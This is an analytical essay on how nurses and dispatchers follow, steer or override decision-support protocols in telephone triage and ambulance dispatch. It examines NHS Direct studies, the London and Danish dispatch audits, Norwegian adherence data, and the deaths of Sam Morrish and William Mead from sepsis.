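Interviews and observation show how such differences arise. In 2000, O'Cathain and colleagues interviewed 24 nurses at 12 NHS Direct sites, for about 40 minutes each. The nurses described a "dual" process in which they formed their own view of the problem while working through the software, then checked whether their view matched its recommendation. If it didn't, they could raise or lower the recommended urgency, although some sites prohibited lowering it.

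As nurses learned the commonly used guidelines, they could also influence the outcome less visibly, by choosing a guideline, and a route through it, that would lead to the disposition they already had in mind. One nurse said she knew the chest pain algorithm would immediately give a high level of urgency. In the invented call, the man has a cough and fleeting chest pain. A nurse convinced that the cough was causing the pain could open the cough protocol and skip the chest pain questions, and the record would show that the nurse had accepted the software's recommendation.

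*Experience and Nurses Use of Computerised Decision Support Systems* (Dowding, Randell and colleagues, 2009) reports the same finding in a different setting. The study combined a reanalysis of 53 interviews about an out-of-hours service that sent its calls to NHS Direct nurses with 80 observed consultations and 11 interviews from two services where nurses saw patients face to face. A nurse at one of these two, a walk-in centre, described "almost engineering the answers" because she knew what the software would recommend if she answered differently.

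The Swedish national helpline gives nurses a particularly simple way to do this. *Observational study of the implementation of telephone advice nursing in Sweden* describes how the nurse identifies the caller's main symptom and the software supplies the urgency level. The choice of symptom therefore largely determines the outcome. *Telenursing: Proper Communication Avoids Malpractice Claims* reports that nurses in both Sweden and the UK have described selecting the "proper" main symptom so that the software confirms their decision, when they should be using it to rule out severe conditions.

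In *National Telephone Advice Nursing in Sweden* (2012), Ernesäter reports that the Swedish nurses' software both supported and inhibited their work. The University of Gävle's *Telenursing in Sweden* reports that nurses interviewed for two studies found the software incomplete and poorly suited to the way they worked, but that it still gave them a sense of security. These studies can't show how common any practice is. Holmström, Gustafsson and colleagues (2019), for example, observed and interviewed six nurses for *Telephone nurses' use of a decision support system*.

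Smith and colleagues give the most detailed account of nurses openly departing from the script. They interviewed nurses, managers and other staff at two NHS Direct sites in 2003 and 2004, holding 64 interviews in all, and spent two two-week periods at each site watching nurses work and listening to calls. By then all sites used the same software, the Clinical Assessment System, which presented one question at a time and did not let nurses bypass any. Nurses still reworded questions, added their own and left out those they thought irrelevant. One asked a mother whether her child's mucus was "frothy, like frothy coffee", which was not in the script.

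Nurses downgraded calls about breathing problems when they could hear that the patient was not out of breath. They also downgraded back pain, because otherwise, as one nurse put it, "you would send everybody to 999", the emergency number. Nurses often upgraded calls because of something the software had not taken into account. One gave the example of a caller with vomiting and diarrhoea who takes insulin for diabetes. The advice on the screen would suit most people with those symptoms but could be dangerous for him, so he is an atypical case in the sense used here.

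Some nurses followed the software against their own judgement because they feared blame or a lawsuit. One said that she sometimes followed the algorithm's path even when she could tell it was unnecessary. Another worried about being reprimanded if she changed an ambulance disposition to home care. Managers also differed on how closely nurses should follow the software. The manager of one site was proud of its record for sticking to protocols, while a national manager expected nurses to change 15% to 20% of dispositions and took a lower rate as a sign that they were not thinking.

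The national manager also said that the service's few adverse incidents were closely correlated with nurses not using the system at all. This is a reason to require nurses to use the software, but it is weak evidence against overrides, because a nurse who works through the questions and then rejects the result has still used the system. Nurses also sometimes had to work without a guideline because the software did not cover the problem, and those calls may already have been riskier.

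In both interview studies, nurses said they relied heavily on the software when they were new. One nurse interviewed by O'Cathain and colleagues said that everyone used it "as a bible for the first six months". Dowding and colleagues report that nurses overrode it more as they gained experience, but returned to it for unfamiliar problems. This pattern is sensible if nurses know the limits of their own knowledge. But the large study of NHS Direct found no relation between a nurse's time in the service and her decisions. The extra overrides may have gone in both directions and cancelled out, or the service may have been too new for the effect to appear. The nurses interviewed in 2000 had worked there for only 13 months on average.

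### Open and hidden departures

Openly overriding the software is safer than choosing a route through it that leads to the advice the nurse already wants to give, even when both lead to the same advice. A nurse who answers the questions honestly and then rejects the disposition has to face the disagreement and give a reason for her decision. The questions may also raise something she had not considered. She loses this check if she picks the route to fit her own conclusion, though she still appears to have used it.

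The service also loses information when a nurse avoids an algorithm instead of overriding it. At NHS Direct, overrides appeared in monthly reports, and Smith and colleagues describe how the central team could review an algorithm that many nurses were overriding. Avoidance did not appear in those reports. An override rate of 15% to 20% therefore understates how often nurses' judgement determined the outcome, and nobody can work out from the records by how much.

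Rules against downgrading may make this worse. O'Cathain and colleagues thought that nurses who steered the software towards the advice they wanted to give were partly protecting themselves, because their advice then matched its recommendation. Employers who score nurses on adherence, as Kaiser Permanente has done with its advice nurses in California, give them a similar reason to make the record show adherence. Even a nurse who intends to follow the software can enter a wrong answer, as happened in the call to NHS Direct about Sam Morrish, a child who died of sepsis.

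Rewording a question, by contrast, can make the script work better. Hanlon, Goode and colleagues, in *NHS Direct: Patient Empowerment or Dependency*, summarise a project that analysed transcripts of 120 calls. They note that callers mean different sensations by words such as "burning" and "sharp", and that a caller may be interpreting the symptoms of a child or an elderly relative. If two callers understand a question differently, asking it in identical words does not produce comparable answers, so a nurse who explains the question may be following the protocol's purpose more closely than one who only reads it out.

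Software can also make the information in calls more uniform without making the decisions more uniform. *Clinical decision support improves quality of telephone triage documentation* (North, Richards and colleagues, 2014) compared 100 notes by 25 nurses at the Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre, 50 written before the nurses had software and 50 after. The average number of symptom features in a note rose from 10.7 to 36.7, partly because the software automatically copied every answer into the note. The nurses could still override the disposition, and North and colleagues warn that the choice of algorithm and path can greatly affect the note's contents.

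### Noise or useful adaptation

The variation can be read as noise. Callers with the same problem received different advice depending on who answered. Meehl's formulas avoid this inconsistency, and NHS Direct had bought software to prevent it.

If each call has one right answer, the variation implies a minimum amount of error. Suppose that 40% of callers to the nurses at the 10th and 90th centiles should have had self-care advice. The nurse at the 10th centile gave it to 22%, so she wrongly referred at least 18% of her callers. The nurse at the 90th centile gave it to 60%, so she wrongly advised at least 20% of her callers to stay at home. If the correct share were different, the errors would be divided differently between the two nurses, but their error rates would still add up to at least 38%.

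The assumption that each call has one right answer is the weak point. Suppose that a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a needless referral, as in the earlier example, and count the harm of a needless referral as 1. For a caller with a 5% chance of an emergency, the expected harm is 1.00 for self-care and 0.95 for referral, so two nurses could disagree about many such callers with little effect. For a caller with a 15% chance, the figures are 3.00 and 0.85, and the choice matters. The NHS Direct figures do not show which kind of caller the nurses disagreed about.

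The other reading is that departures are useful adaptations. In *Telephone triage, expert systems and clinical expertise*, Greatbatch, Hanlon and colleagues (2005) found that NHS Direct nurses used the software in a range of ways, put their own expertise first and gave callers an individual service. They argue that rules capture only part of what experts do, so attempts to standardise the service would have limited success. Hanlon and colleagues go further and suggest that trusting nurses may itself reduce risk.

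Adaptation probably explains many individual departures, such as the upgrade for the caller with diabetes, but it doesn't explain the differences between nurses' averages well. Nurses who adapt equally well to individual callers should still have similar overall rates after 200 calls each from a similar population. Rates as far apart as 22% and 60% suggest that much of the variation came from the nurses' own habits, confidence or tolerance of risk.

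Nurses differ in what they can safely do by telephone, so a nurse practitioner may be right to settle a call that a practice nurse would be right to pass on. This may explain some of the variation in ESTEEM. It would therefore be a mistake to tell practice nurses to copy the lowest follow-up rate, even though Varley and colleagues calculate that a rate of about 65% would save practices a good deal of work if the advice were appropriate.

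Neither reading shows which nurses were right. The cautious ones may have caught emergencies that their colleagues missed, or may have sent hundreds of people to appointments they did not need. Calls that go to whichever nurse is free are assigned almost at random, so researchers could find out by comparing hospital admissions and deaths among the callers of the most and least cautious nurses. If serious outcomes after self-care advice affected 2 callers per 1,000 with the cautious nurses and 4 per 1,000 with the others, about 12,000 calls in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The NHS Direct study had roughly that many calls for each fifth of its nurses, but did not evaluate whether their decisions were appropriate.

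## Ambulance dispatch in London and Denmark: what followed when staff departed from the protocol

Ambulance crews see most patients soon after the call, so ambulance services can check decisions made on the phone in a way that NHS Direct could not. A study in London used the crews' findings to check whether dispatchers were right to upgrade certain calls. In Denmark, a panel of doctors started with callers who had died and reviewed their calls. Both groups of researchers favoured following the protocol, but their evidence is weaker than their conclusions suggest.

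### Upgrades in London

Codes in the Medical Priority Dispatch System have named levels of urgency, including Charlie, Delta and Echo, in increasing order. Jeff Clawson and colleagues used a year of London Ambulance Service records to compare patients whom dispatchers had raised from Charlie to Delta with patients left at Charlie, and patients raised to Echo with those at Delta. If dispatchers can hear danger that the questions miss, the upgraded patients should have been sicker.

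The study's two measures of severity were cardiac arrest and whether the ambulance crew took the patient to hospital as an emergency, with blue lights. An odds ratio above 1 means the upgraded patients did worse.

| Upgrade | Urgent transport, odds ratio (95% CI) | Cardiac arrest, odds ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie to Delta | 0.89 (0.34 to 2.33) | 0 (0 to 41) |
| To Echo, compared with Delta | 1.17 (0 to 7.12) | 0 (0 to 70) |

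None of these differences was statistically significant. Clawson and colleagues concluded that the study contradicts the belief that dispatchers can accurately tell when a patient needs more than the protocol indicates. HMP Global Learning Network's *Dispatchers vs. MPDS* (2007) reprints the abstract with a comment by Angelo Salvucci, medical director of two Californian ambulance agencies. Salvucci called the study "good evidence" for structured protocols and recommended that services monitor adherence.

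The confidence intervals are too wide for that. If crews took 10% of the patients left at Charlie to hospital as emergencies, the interval for urgent transport would allow a rate of anywhere from 3.6% to 20.6% among upgraded patients. At the lower end, dispatchers would have been upgrading the wrong people, and at the upper end they would have been picking out patients with about twice the risk of those left at Charlie. The cardiac arrest result is even less informative. An odds ratio of 0 means only that no upgraded patient had an arrest. If one in 1,000 patients left at Charlie had one, the interval would still allow a rate of about 4% among upgraded patients.

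The width of a confidence interval depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, so the interval for the main result can be used to estimate how many patients were upgraded. If the comparison group was much larger and 10% of it went to hospital urgently, about 50 patients were upgraded, and four or five of them went to hospital urgently. A study would need about 125 upgrades to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

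The choice of outcome is another problem. An upgraded patient gets help sooner, which may prevent the deterioration that would have shown the dispatcher was right. Urgent transport also depends on the crew's judgement, which Clawson has elsewhere rejected as a test of dispatch. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, add that many of paramedics' treatment and transport decisions are independent of the patient's need as determined at dispatch. If so, those decisions are also a poor test of whether a dispatcher was right to upgrade.

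Every patient in the comparison had already gone through the protocol, and the study tested only dispatchers' decisions to raise the priority it assigned. The result is therefore not evidence about dispatchers who work without a protocol, although Clawson and colleagues took it as support for the idea that protocols are generally more accurate than individual judgement.

Clawson also had a stake in the answer. According to EMS1's *Q&A* (2015), he invented the system, co-founded the body that sets its standards, and was chief executive of the company that licenses the software. This is a reason to accept the conclusion only as far as the figures support it, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. In the interview, Clawson says that a guideline means "you may" and a protocol means "you shall". But as a young doctor in a crowded New Orleans clinic, he dismissed protocols as a cookbook until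 he tried one and got through his patients twice as fast.

His best argument in the interview is that dispatchers need written instructions for rare events, such as a mass shooting, because they may never have handled one before the first real call. This is a good reason to write protocols for rare emergencies that people can foresee, but it does not help when the right decision depends on something about the patient that nobody thought to include in the protocol.

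### Same-day deaths in Denmark

In 2011 Denmark moved the assessment of medical emergency calls from the police to centres staffed by nurses, paramedics and doctors, who use the Danish Index for Emergency Care. Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues (2014) looked for the worst failures of the new system in *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch*. The study covered July 2011 to the end of 2012 in three regions with 75% of the country's population.

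The study started with 94,488 callers whom staff had put at levels B to E, meaning not urgent enough for an ambulance with lights and sirens. Of these, 192 died on the day of the call. The records held too little information to judge 40 of the deaths, which left 152. Three consultant anaesthesiologists with long experience of ambulance work and no connection to the centres read the patients' charts, listened to the recordings and then met for two days to classify each death. They considered only what the call-taker had done. They classified a death as preventable if they were highly certain that a different assessment could have prevented it, and as potentially preventable if a different assessment might have.

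The panel found no definitely preventable deaths and 18 potentially preventable ones, or about one for every 5,249 callers. Dispatchers probably could not have prevented most of the other deaths. In one of these cases, a 91-year-old woman with stomach pain reached hospital awake and with normal vital signs. Doctors found a ruptured artery, but she declined treatment and died seven hours after the call.

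In 13 of the 18 potentially preventable deaths, the call-taker had not used the index or had used it incorrectly. In one case, a son found his 77-year-old mother on the floor and called for help. He said she might have a broken arm and mentioned twice that she was having severe difficulty breathing. The call-taker coded the call as a possible fracture, at level B. The mother was in cardiac arrest when the ambulance arrived, about 11 minutes after it was dispatched. The crew called for a doctor, who reached her 24 minutes after the original call, and she was declared dead eight minutes later. The panel thought the call-taker should have chosen the breathing category and level A, which would have sent an ambulance and a doctor together.

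This patient was typical. Every dispatch protocol screens for severe breathlessness, and the son had mentioned it without being asked. The call-taker seems to have settled on the injury and considered nothing else.

In the other five deaths, the call-taker had responded adequately to what the caller reported. In one case, a man rang about his 62-year-old wife, who had difficulty breathing. The nurse could hear her talking and yelling in the background and chose the level B entry for breathing difficulty that is gradually getting worse. The ambulance arrived six and a half minutes after dispatch, and the crew found her blue and struggling for air. Her heart then stopped. A doctor arrived ten minutes after the crew requested one, but resuscitation failed. The panel thought the nurse had applied the index properly, but that sending a doctor at once might have saved the patient.

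The nurse's reasoning is easy to follow, because someone who can yell is moving air. Nurses at NHS Direct downgraded breathing calls on similar grounds. The Danish case shows that such a cue can mislead, but one death is not enough to estimate how often it does.

Andersen and colleagues concluded that following the index more closely could make dispatch safer, and staff at the centres generally had the same impression. Accepting this conclusion requires knowing how often call-takers departed from the index when nobody died.

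### The missing denominator

Call-takers departed from the index in 13 of the 18 deaths, but this does not show that departures raised the risk of death. If call-takers departed from the index just as often in ordinary calls, there would be no sign of extra risk. Andersen and colleagues did not measure adherence among the survivors, or report it for the 134 deaths that the panel considered unpreventable.

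They do cite a figure from Norway, whose index comes from the same American guidelines, and describe it as showing that call-takers followed the protocol in 75% of calls. If Danish staff departed from theirs in the remaining 25%, the 94,488 callers would divide into 23,622 departures with 13 deaths and 70,866 adherent calls with five. That is 5.5 deaths per 10,000 callers against 0.7, so the risk after a departure would be

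(13 / 0.25) ÷ (5 / 0.75) = 7.8 times as high.

The Norwegian figure comes from operators' own reports, so it does not directly measure departures. In *Variations in contact patterns and dispatch guideline adherence*, Ellensen, Hunskaar and colleagues (2014) asked operators how often they did eleven things during a real emergency call, such as starting at the top of a symptom card. The 272 operators' average score was 3.95 out of 5, where 4 meant "often", or more than 75% of the time. Their main reason for not using the index was that they could find the criteria in the software they used to record calls, although it offered no decision support. A third said they already knew the index.

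Operators' accounts of how they handle calls can differ widely from what they do. In an earlier Norwegian study of calls about intoxication, which Ellensen and colleagues cite, 99% of operators said they used the index, but recordings showed that they established whether the patient was conscious in only 64% of calls.

Call recordings give a better basis for the calculation. For *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval*, Ellensen, Wisborg and colleagues (2016) listened to 299 calls from seven Norwegian centres. The index lists criteria from the most to the least urgent, and the operator is supposed to rule out each one before moving down. The researchers counted the more urgent criteria that the operator had passed over, and checked whether the operator had confirmed the location and the patient's consciousness within a minute. The overall adherence they report, 80%, is an average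 score on these three tests, and only 54% of calls passed all three. The implied risk in Denmark therefore depends on which failures count as a departure.

| What counts as a departure | Share of Norwegian calls | Implied risk in Denmark, compared with adherent calls |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more urgent criteria passed over | 25% | 7.8 times |
| At least one urgent criterion passed over | 36% | 4.6 times |
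| Any of the three tests failed | 46% | 3.1 times |

The share in the first row happens to match the survey's. The true share for the Danish callers may well be higher, because the audit covered only calls that staff considered less urgent, and Norwegian operators followed the protocol less closely in such calls. A higher share would lower the ratio.

All three ratios are illustrations, not estimates, because they use a rate from another country and depend on 18 deaths. Even if 25% were exactly right, chance alone could put the ratio anywhere between about 2.6 and 28.

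Hindsight is a more serious problem than chance. The reviewers knew that every patient had died and had to say what the centre should or could have done differently, and a skipped question is an obvious answer. They may therefore have looked harder for errors than they would have if the patients had survived, and may have been readier to call a death potentially preventable when they had found an error. If a panel that did not know the outcomes moved only three of the 13 deaths into the other group, the first ratio would fall from 7.8 to 3.75. A Finnish study of lower-priority calls, cited by Andersen and colleagues, classed 34% of deaths as preventable or potentially avoidable, compared with 12% in Denmark. Some of that gap may be due to reviewers using different thresholds for calling a death preventable.

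The audit also could not detect departures that helped, because a call-taker who ignored the index and sent an ambulance with lights and sirens would have put the patient at level A, outside the study. The study drew its calls from the 61% that had both a valid patient number and an index code. Andersen and colleagues found no sign that the missing data were selective, but a missing code can mean that the call-taker did not complete the protocol, so the excluded calls probably included some departures.

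Misusing the index probably made deaths more common in this group, since the 77-year-old woman's case shows a clear way for it to happen and every version of the calculation points in the same direction. The size of the effect is unknown. Most of these departures were probably mistakes in using the protocol, such as failing to pick the breathing category for a breathless woman, rather than considered decisions to reject a recommendation. Such mistakes are weak evidence about dispatchers who complete the questions and then decide that the patient sounds worse than the code.

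### Callers who fit no category

Call-takers had coded seven of the 18 potentially preventable deaths as "unclear problem", the category used when no other fits. The comparison with the other deaths makes it harder to treat this as evidence that protocols fail with atypical cases.

The "unclear problem" category accounted for 66 of the 152 deaths (43%). The panel judged 7 of those 66 potentially preventable (11%), compared with 11 of the other 86 (13%), so deaths in this category were no more likely than the others to be blamed on the assessment. If the category made up 19% of the audited calls, as it did in the Copenhagen data of Møller and colleagues, these callers died on the same day at about 3.3 times the rate of other callers.

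That is a good reason to worry about such callers, but not all of them are atypical cases. According to Ellensen and colleagues' 2014 survey, the equivalent Norwegian category covers both callers who give too little information and callers whose problem is clear but matches no card. Some operators may also choose it to avoid searching for the right card. The category accounted for 20% of Norwegian calls, ranging from 10% at one centre to 42% at another, and differences between patients are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. The share of these calls treated as acute also varied, from none at one centre to 53% at another.

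When a caller's problem really fits no category, the protocol has few specific questions for it, so the call-taker's judgement determines the priority whether or not the record shows adherence. A sensible service would treat "unclear problem" as a reason to ask a colleague or send help sooner, rather than as an ordinary category with a low default priority.

English coroners' reports describe cases that are atypical in the stricter sense. The law firm Browne Jacobson summarises two in which men with persistently bleeding head injuries got a category 3 response, which has a target of two hours. One ambulance took nearly eight hours, and both men died shortly after reaching hospital. The coroners noted that the Academies' protocol did not take into account whether a patient with such an injury was taking blood thinners. A dispatcher who knew about the medicine could have seen the danger, but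 dispatchers will usually not know if the script has no question about it. Adding one is a more dependable remedy than freedom to override, which would have helped only if the caller had happened to mention the medicine.

In another case, the rules seem to have left no room for judgement. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Peter Coates* concerns a man with very severe lung disease who died in 2019 after his home lost power. The inquest heard that his call could not have received a category 1 response, the fastest, because he was conscious and breathing. The coroner thought the ambulance's delay had possibly contributed to his death.

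A slow response can also harm a patient even when the dispatcher uses the protocol correctly. In 2024 a woman told the London Ambulance Service that her partner, who had a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck), was having real trouble breathing. The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch's *Request for Secondary Case Review* (2026) found that the dispatcher had followed the protocol and reached the correct Delta code, for which the Academies recommend an immediate response with lights and sirens. But the dispatcher told the caller that the response would take about an hour. The reviewer concluded that the delay was likely a factor in the poor outcome.

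In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *William Puplett Prevention of future deaths report* (2025), the coroner also asked the Academies to consider adding a question about whether suction equipment was available and whether anyone present could use it, with a category 1 response (the fastest) if the answer was no. The dispatcher had asked about "special equipment", and the caller had mentioned a nebuliser "and that sort of thing". The Academies' reviewer thought it reasonable to assume from this that there was no suitable equipment. That assumption did not change the code under the existing protocol, but it would have led to a category 1 response under the coroner's proposal.

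### Newer evidence on adherence

More recent studies have looked more closely at adherence than at overrides. In the Norwegian recordings, dispatch was slower when operators departed from the index. The median time from answering the call to sending an ambulance was 2 minutes 17 seconds when the operator had covered all the more urgent criteria, and 3 minutes 48 seconds when the operator had skipped two or more. Ellensen and colleagues infer that failing to use the criteria as intended delays the ambulance. Confusing calls may also explain the link, because they take longer and are harder to fit to a list. Less urgent calls had lower adherence and slower dispatch. The study did not follow the patients.

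Cardiac arrest calls provide a clearer test of departures from the protocol, because the rule is simple and the ambulance crew can confirm whether the patient was in arrest. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a systematic review, identifies poor adherence to the protocol as one of the main reasons dispatchers miss arrests. It also cites a study in which dispatchers took longer to identify an arrest when they pursued the caller's main complaint before asking about consciousness and breathing.

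Watkins, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, listened to English emergency calls to find out what closer adherence to the protocol might achieve. Under the protocol, an unconscious patient with absent or abnormal breathing should get a cardiac arrest code. Among 184 confirmed arrests, callers used words that met this rule in 79.8%, and call handlers assigned the code in 72.8%. The confidence interval for this gap of 7 percentage points runs from −1.8 to 15.7, so there may be no real difference. The researchers also counted symptoms mentioned at any point in the call, so they may have included some that callers described only after the handler had chosen a code.

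Watkins and colleagues suggest that stricter adherence may improve recognition, but based on their figures it could also produce many more false alarms. The handlers raised 74 false alarms. Applying the rule mechanically to the callers' words, with a specificity of 95.7%, would have raised about 600 among the roughly 14,000 calls with similar codes. It would have recognised about 13 more arrests and raised about 530 more false alarms, or 41 for each additional arrest. Many people would accept that ratio for a cardiac arrest, though perhaps not when no ambulances are free. The estimate is rough because it relies on a sample of 181 calls without an arrest.

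So the handlers' judgement seems to have filtered out a great many false alarms while perhaps missing a few arrests. Skill alone does not explain their decisions, however. After adjustment for age and the symptoms that callers reported, the odds that a handler would recognise an arrest were 60% lower if the patient was a woman. In a 2024 interview study, *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, dispatchers also thought that following the protocol to the letter increased over-triage, but many did so anyway, partly to protect themselves against complaints.

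A Swedish study is relevant to the common advice to ask a clinician when in doubt. Swedish emergency dispatchers need no medical background but can bring in a nurse, who then becomes responsible for the priority. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022) compared the priorities with the ambulance crews' assessments. Under-triage was 32.0% with a nurse and 22.9% without one. Among patients whom crews considered most urgent, 54.6% had been identified when dispatchers worked alone and 29.6% when a nurse was involved.

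The nurses missed most of the urgent patients among the calls referred to them, which is evidence against assuming that a second opinion solves the problem of difficult calls. But this does not show that nurses make dispatch worse. The dispatchers chose which calls to refer, with no set criteria, and presumably kept the obvious emergencies, so the urgent patients who reached a nurse were likely to be the ones who did not sound urgent.

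### How to test whether overrides help

In both the Swedish and London studies, staff did not override or refer calls at random, so the calls they treated differently were different to begin with. Researchers in other fields have found ways to deal with this problem.

An ambulance service could test whether overrides help by randomising when dispatchers are free to make them. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) describes an experiment that gave managers at a car-parts retailer the power to override a data-driven tool. Their overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions. An ambulance service could randomly assign weeks in which dispatchers may upgrade calls on their own and weeks in which they need a colleague's agreement. It would have to count harm to all callers, not only to those whose calls dispatchers upgraded.

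Another approach uses differences between decision-makers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendation. Outcomes were visible for only some defendants, since a person in jail cannot miss a court date. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. An average across all judges would have hidden the minority who did not do worse. Dispatch centres could look for a similar minority by comparing staff in the way suggested earlier for cautious and less cautious nurses at NHS Direct.

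The easiest study would leave patients' care unchanged. Dispatchers would record how worried they were about every patient before the software displayed its code. Researchers would then check whether, among patients with the same code, those who had worried the dispatcher more had worse vital signs when the crew arrived. The crew would not know what the dispatcher had recorded. This would show whether dispatchers notice something that the protocol misses, including in the many calls where they feel uneasy but accept the recommendation. It would also show whether patients who worried the dispatcher less were less ill, which matters for downgrades.

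It would take even less work to find out how often Danish staff departed from the index when the patient survived. Researchers could take the recordings of the 152 deaths, match each with calls about four survivors who had a similar complaint, and ask raters who did not know the outcomes to judge whether staff followed the index. If staff departed from it in 25% of the survivors' calls, the study would have a better than 90% chance of detecting odds of departure twice as high in the calls about patients who died.

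## Two children with sepsis: a wrong answer entered, and a script that missed the signs

Comparing deaths with survivors can show whether departing from a protocol is dangerous, but a close investigation of one call better shows how things go wrong. England has several such investigations of calls about children with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early sepsis can look like flu or a stomach bug, and a child can die of it within hours. In 2010 a nurse entered a wrong answer into a script that would otherwise have sent a three-year-old boy to hospital. In 2014 a call handler took a one-year-old's mother through a script whose questions were poorly suited to sepsis.

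### Sam Morrish and the question about blood

Sam Morrish had been ill for about a week, during a flu epidemic, when his mother rang NHS Direct at 6.20pm on 22 December 2010. The Health Service Ombudsman's *An avoidable death of a three-year-old child from sepsis*, published in June 2014, describes the call from a recording. A health adviser without clinical training took the first details. She recorded that Sam had vomited something other than milk or food, summarised the problem as vomiting brown lumps, and passed the call to a nurse. The nurse opened the protocol for vomiting in children aged one to four. The Ombudsman's adviser on NHS Direct, a registered nurse, thought this was the right choice.

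Mrs Morrish described Sam's vomit as clear fluid with dark brown lumps and "glutinous" strands, and asked whether this was blood. The nurse replied that blood in vomit usually looks like coffee grounds. Mrs Morrish said you could call the strands coffee-coloured. The nurse said she was not too concerned, because Sam had vomited only once that day and the vomit was not completely brown. She recorded "no" to the question about blood. If she had recorded "yes", the advice would have been to take him to an emergency department as soon as possible. Instead, she referred him to the out-of-hours GP service as a non-urgent case, with a response due within six hours.

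The nurse had recorded two other answers without enough information. She recorded that Sam could be roused, although his mother had said he was asleep and had not been asked to try to wake him. She also ruled out a dangerous rash without asking about pinprick spots or bluish skin, perhaps because a GP had told the family that the rash was viral.

The script was not at fault here. It contained the right question, and the caller gave the information needed to answer it correctly. The nurse did not need to suspect sepsis, because a "yes" to the question about blood would have sent Sam to hospital whatever the cause. A script can protect a patient even when nobody on the call knows what is wrong, but only if the answers are accurate.

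Software might have caught the error. "Vomiting brown lumps" and "no blood" don't strictly contradict each other, but together they need an explanation. A prompt to confirm the second answer would have taken a few seconds.

The wrong answer also misled people who had not heard the call. A GP rang back at 7.12pm and got no reply, and no doctor tried again until 9.19pm, partly because NHS Direct had classed the case as non-urgent. The Ombudsman's adviser on out-of-hours care thought it reasonable for the GPs to rely on that assessment. Sam reached hospital at about 10.30pm, about three hours later than he would have if the nurse had sent him directly, and died shortly after 5am. The Ombudsman found that his surgery, the out-of-hours service and the hospital had also failed him, and that he would have survived with appropriate care.

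### The upgrade that the nurse did not make

The Ombudsman found a second error in the same call. By the end of it, the nurse knew that Sam had passed no urine since mid-morning, was breathing fast and shallowly, and had a fever. The Ombudsman thought that, even without the blood, it should have been clear that he needed fuller investigation and was likely to need fluids through a drip, which an out-of-hours GP could not give him. The nurse could have used her authority to make the GP referral urgent, for a response within two hours, or to send him to an emergency department.

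The two errors need different remedies. Entering "no" was a failure to follow the script. Freedom to override the script would not have prevented it, but better questioning and regular audits might have. Not upgrading the case was an error of judgement made after the script had given its result, and a nurse required to accept every disposition would have made the same mistake.

The errors were partly related, however. When the NHS Direct adviser argued for a more urgent disposition, his first reason was that Sam seemed to be vomiting blood, and he accepted that a GP referral might have been appropriate for dehydration alone. A nurse who had convinced herself that there was no blood had less reason to upgrade the disposition.

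The nurse had noticed the lack of urine and included it in her summary for the GPs. Mrs Morrish remembered her as more concerned about it than about the vomit. But she passed on her concern as a note without changing the disposition, and the note did not move Sam up the queue. Interviews with NHS Direct nurses showed that they often overrode the software when something worried them, but this nurse did not, although she was qualified and had a good reason and full authority to do so.

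Six months before William Mead died, the Ombudsman also recommended that NHS England review the questions call handlers on the new 111 service had to ask.

### William Mead and the signs outside the script

William, a 12-month-old who lived in Cornwall, died of blood poisoning that followed a chest infection. His mother had rung NHS 111 the day before, on 13 December 2014, after he had been vomiting. NHS England's *South West Region* summarises the June 2015 inquest, which identified missed opportunities for earlier diagnosis, and the investigation NHS England then published.

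The person who took the 111 call had no clinical training and was using the NHS Pathways software. Pulse's *NHS 111 ‘not sensitive enough’ to pick up potentially fatal conditions* reports that the investigators concluded the software had "limited sensitivity to red flags relating to sepsis". They added that its structured questions did not easily identify subtle changes in a child who was getting worse. It could miss a sudden drop in temperature, which parents usually take as good news but which can be a sign of sepsis in a child who otherwise seems worse. Sam's mother had found it odd that his temperature had come down while he looked so much more ill.

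"Limited sensitivity" was a judgement based on one death, not a rate measured across all the children with sepsis whose parents rang 111.

The investigators also criticised how the handler used the script. According to the findings published by Healthcare Leader, the handler should have recognised from William's symptoms and recent medical history that the call was complex, and asked a clinician for help. The handler also did not probe some of the answers enough. Nursing Standard's *Mother of baby who died of sepsis calls for NHS 111* reports that the missed questions were about William's breathing and his limp body. However, William did not have all the classic signs of sepsis, so even thorough questioning might not have been enough.

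Jeremy Hunt, then Health Secretary, discussed these findings in the House of Commons in January 2016. He said the missed opportunities were not direct serious failings by individuals. He said the service trained call advisers not to deviate from their script, but that they needed to learn when to probe further, how to recognise a complex call and when to bring in a clinician (Parallel Parliament, *William Mead*, 2016).

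There is little contradiction in excusing the handler for following the script and then asking for something more, if probing is part of following the script. A handler who gets a vague answer about a baby's breathing can't record it correctly without asking another question, so probing counts as adherence as defined here. Recognising a complex call is different, because the handler has to judge that the script's questions are not enough for this child. A service that trains people never to deviate is likely to discourage both probing and recognising complex calls.

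### Would a clinician have heard it?

William was crying in the background during the call. BBC News' *NHS 111 'missed chances to save sepsis baby William Mead'* reports that investigators thought a medically trained person would probably have recognised the cries as those of a distressed child who needed urgent attention. Nursing Standard reports only that a clinician "might" have picked up on them.

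William's mother, Melissa Mead, wanted a nurse or paramedic to take every 111 call about a child. Peter Holden, a former negotiator for the GPs' committee, told Pulse that triage needs the most experienced person and that a lay person running a program was bound to fail. A clinician would probably have had a better chance of recognising William's condition. But GPs had seen him six times in the preceding months without recognising how serious his chest infection was, and a qualified nurse took the call about Sam. So replacing call handlers with nurses would reduce this kind of error but not eliminate it.

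### The changes of 2016

NHS England (2016) delayed the next release of NHS Pathways to include changes for young children. The release went live from 9 May 2016.

| Age group | Change | Least urgent disposition allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns, infants and toddlers | New question on whether the child is severely ill and has cold hands or feet | Not stated |
| Under 1 year | New rule for a child who is cool, cold or clammy, even with no other symptom on the temperature question | Emergency department within 1 hour |
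| 1 to 5 years | Clearer guidance on the question about confusion | Urgent primary care within 2 hours |

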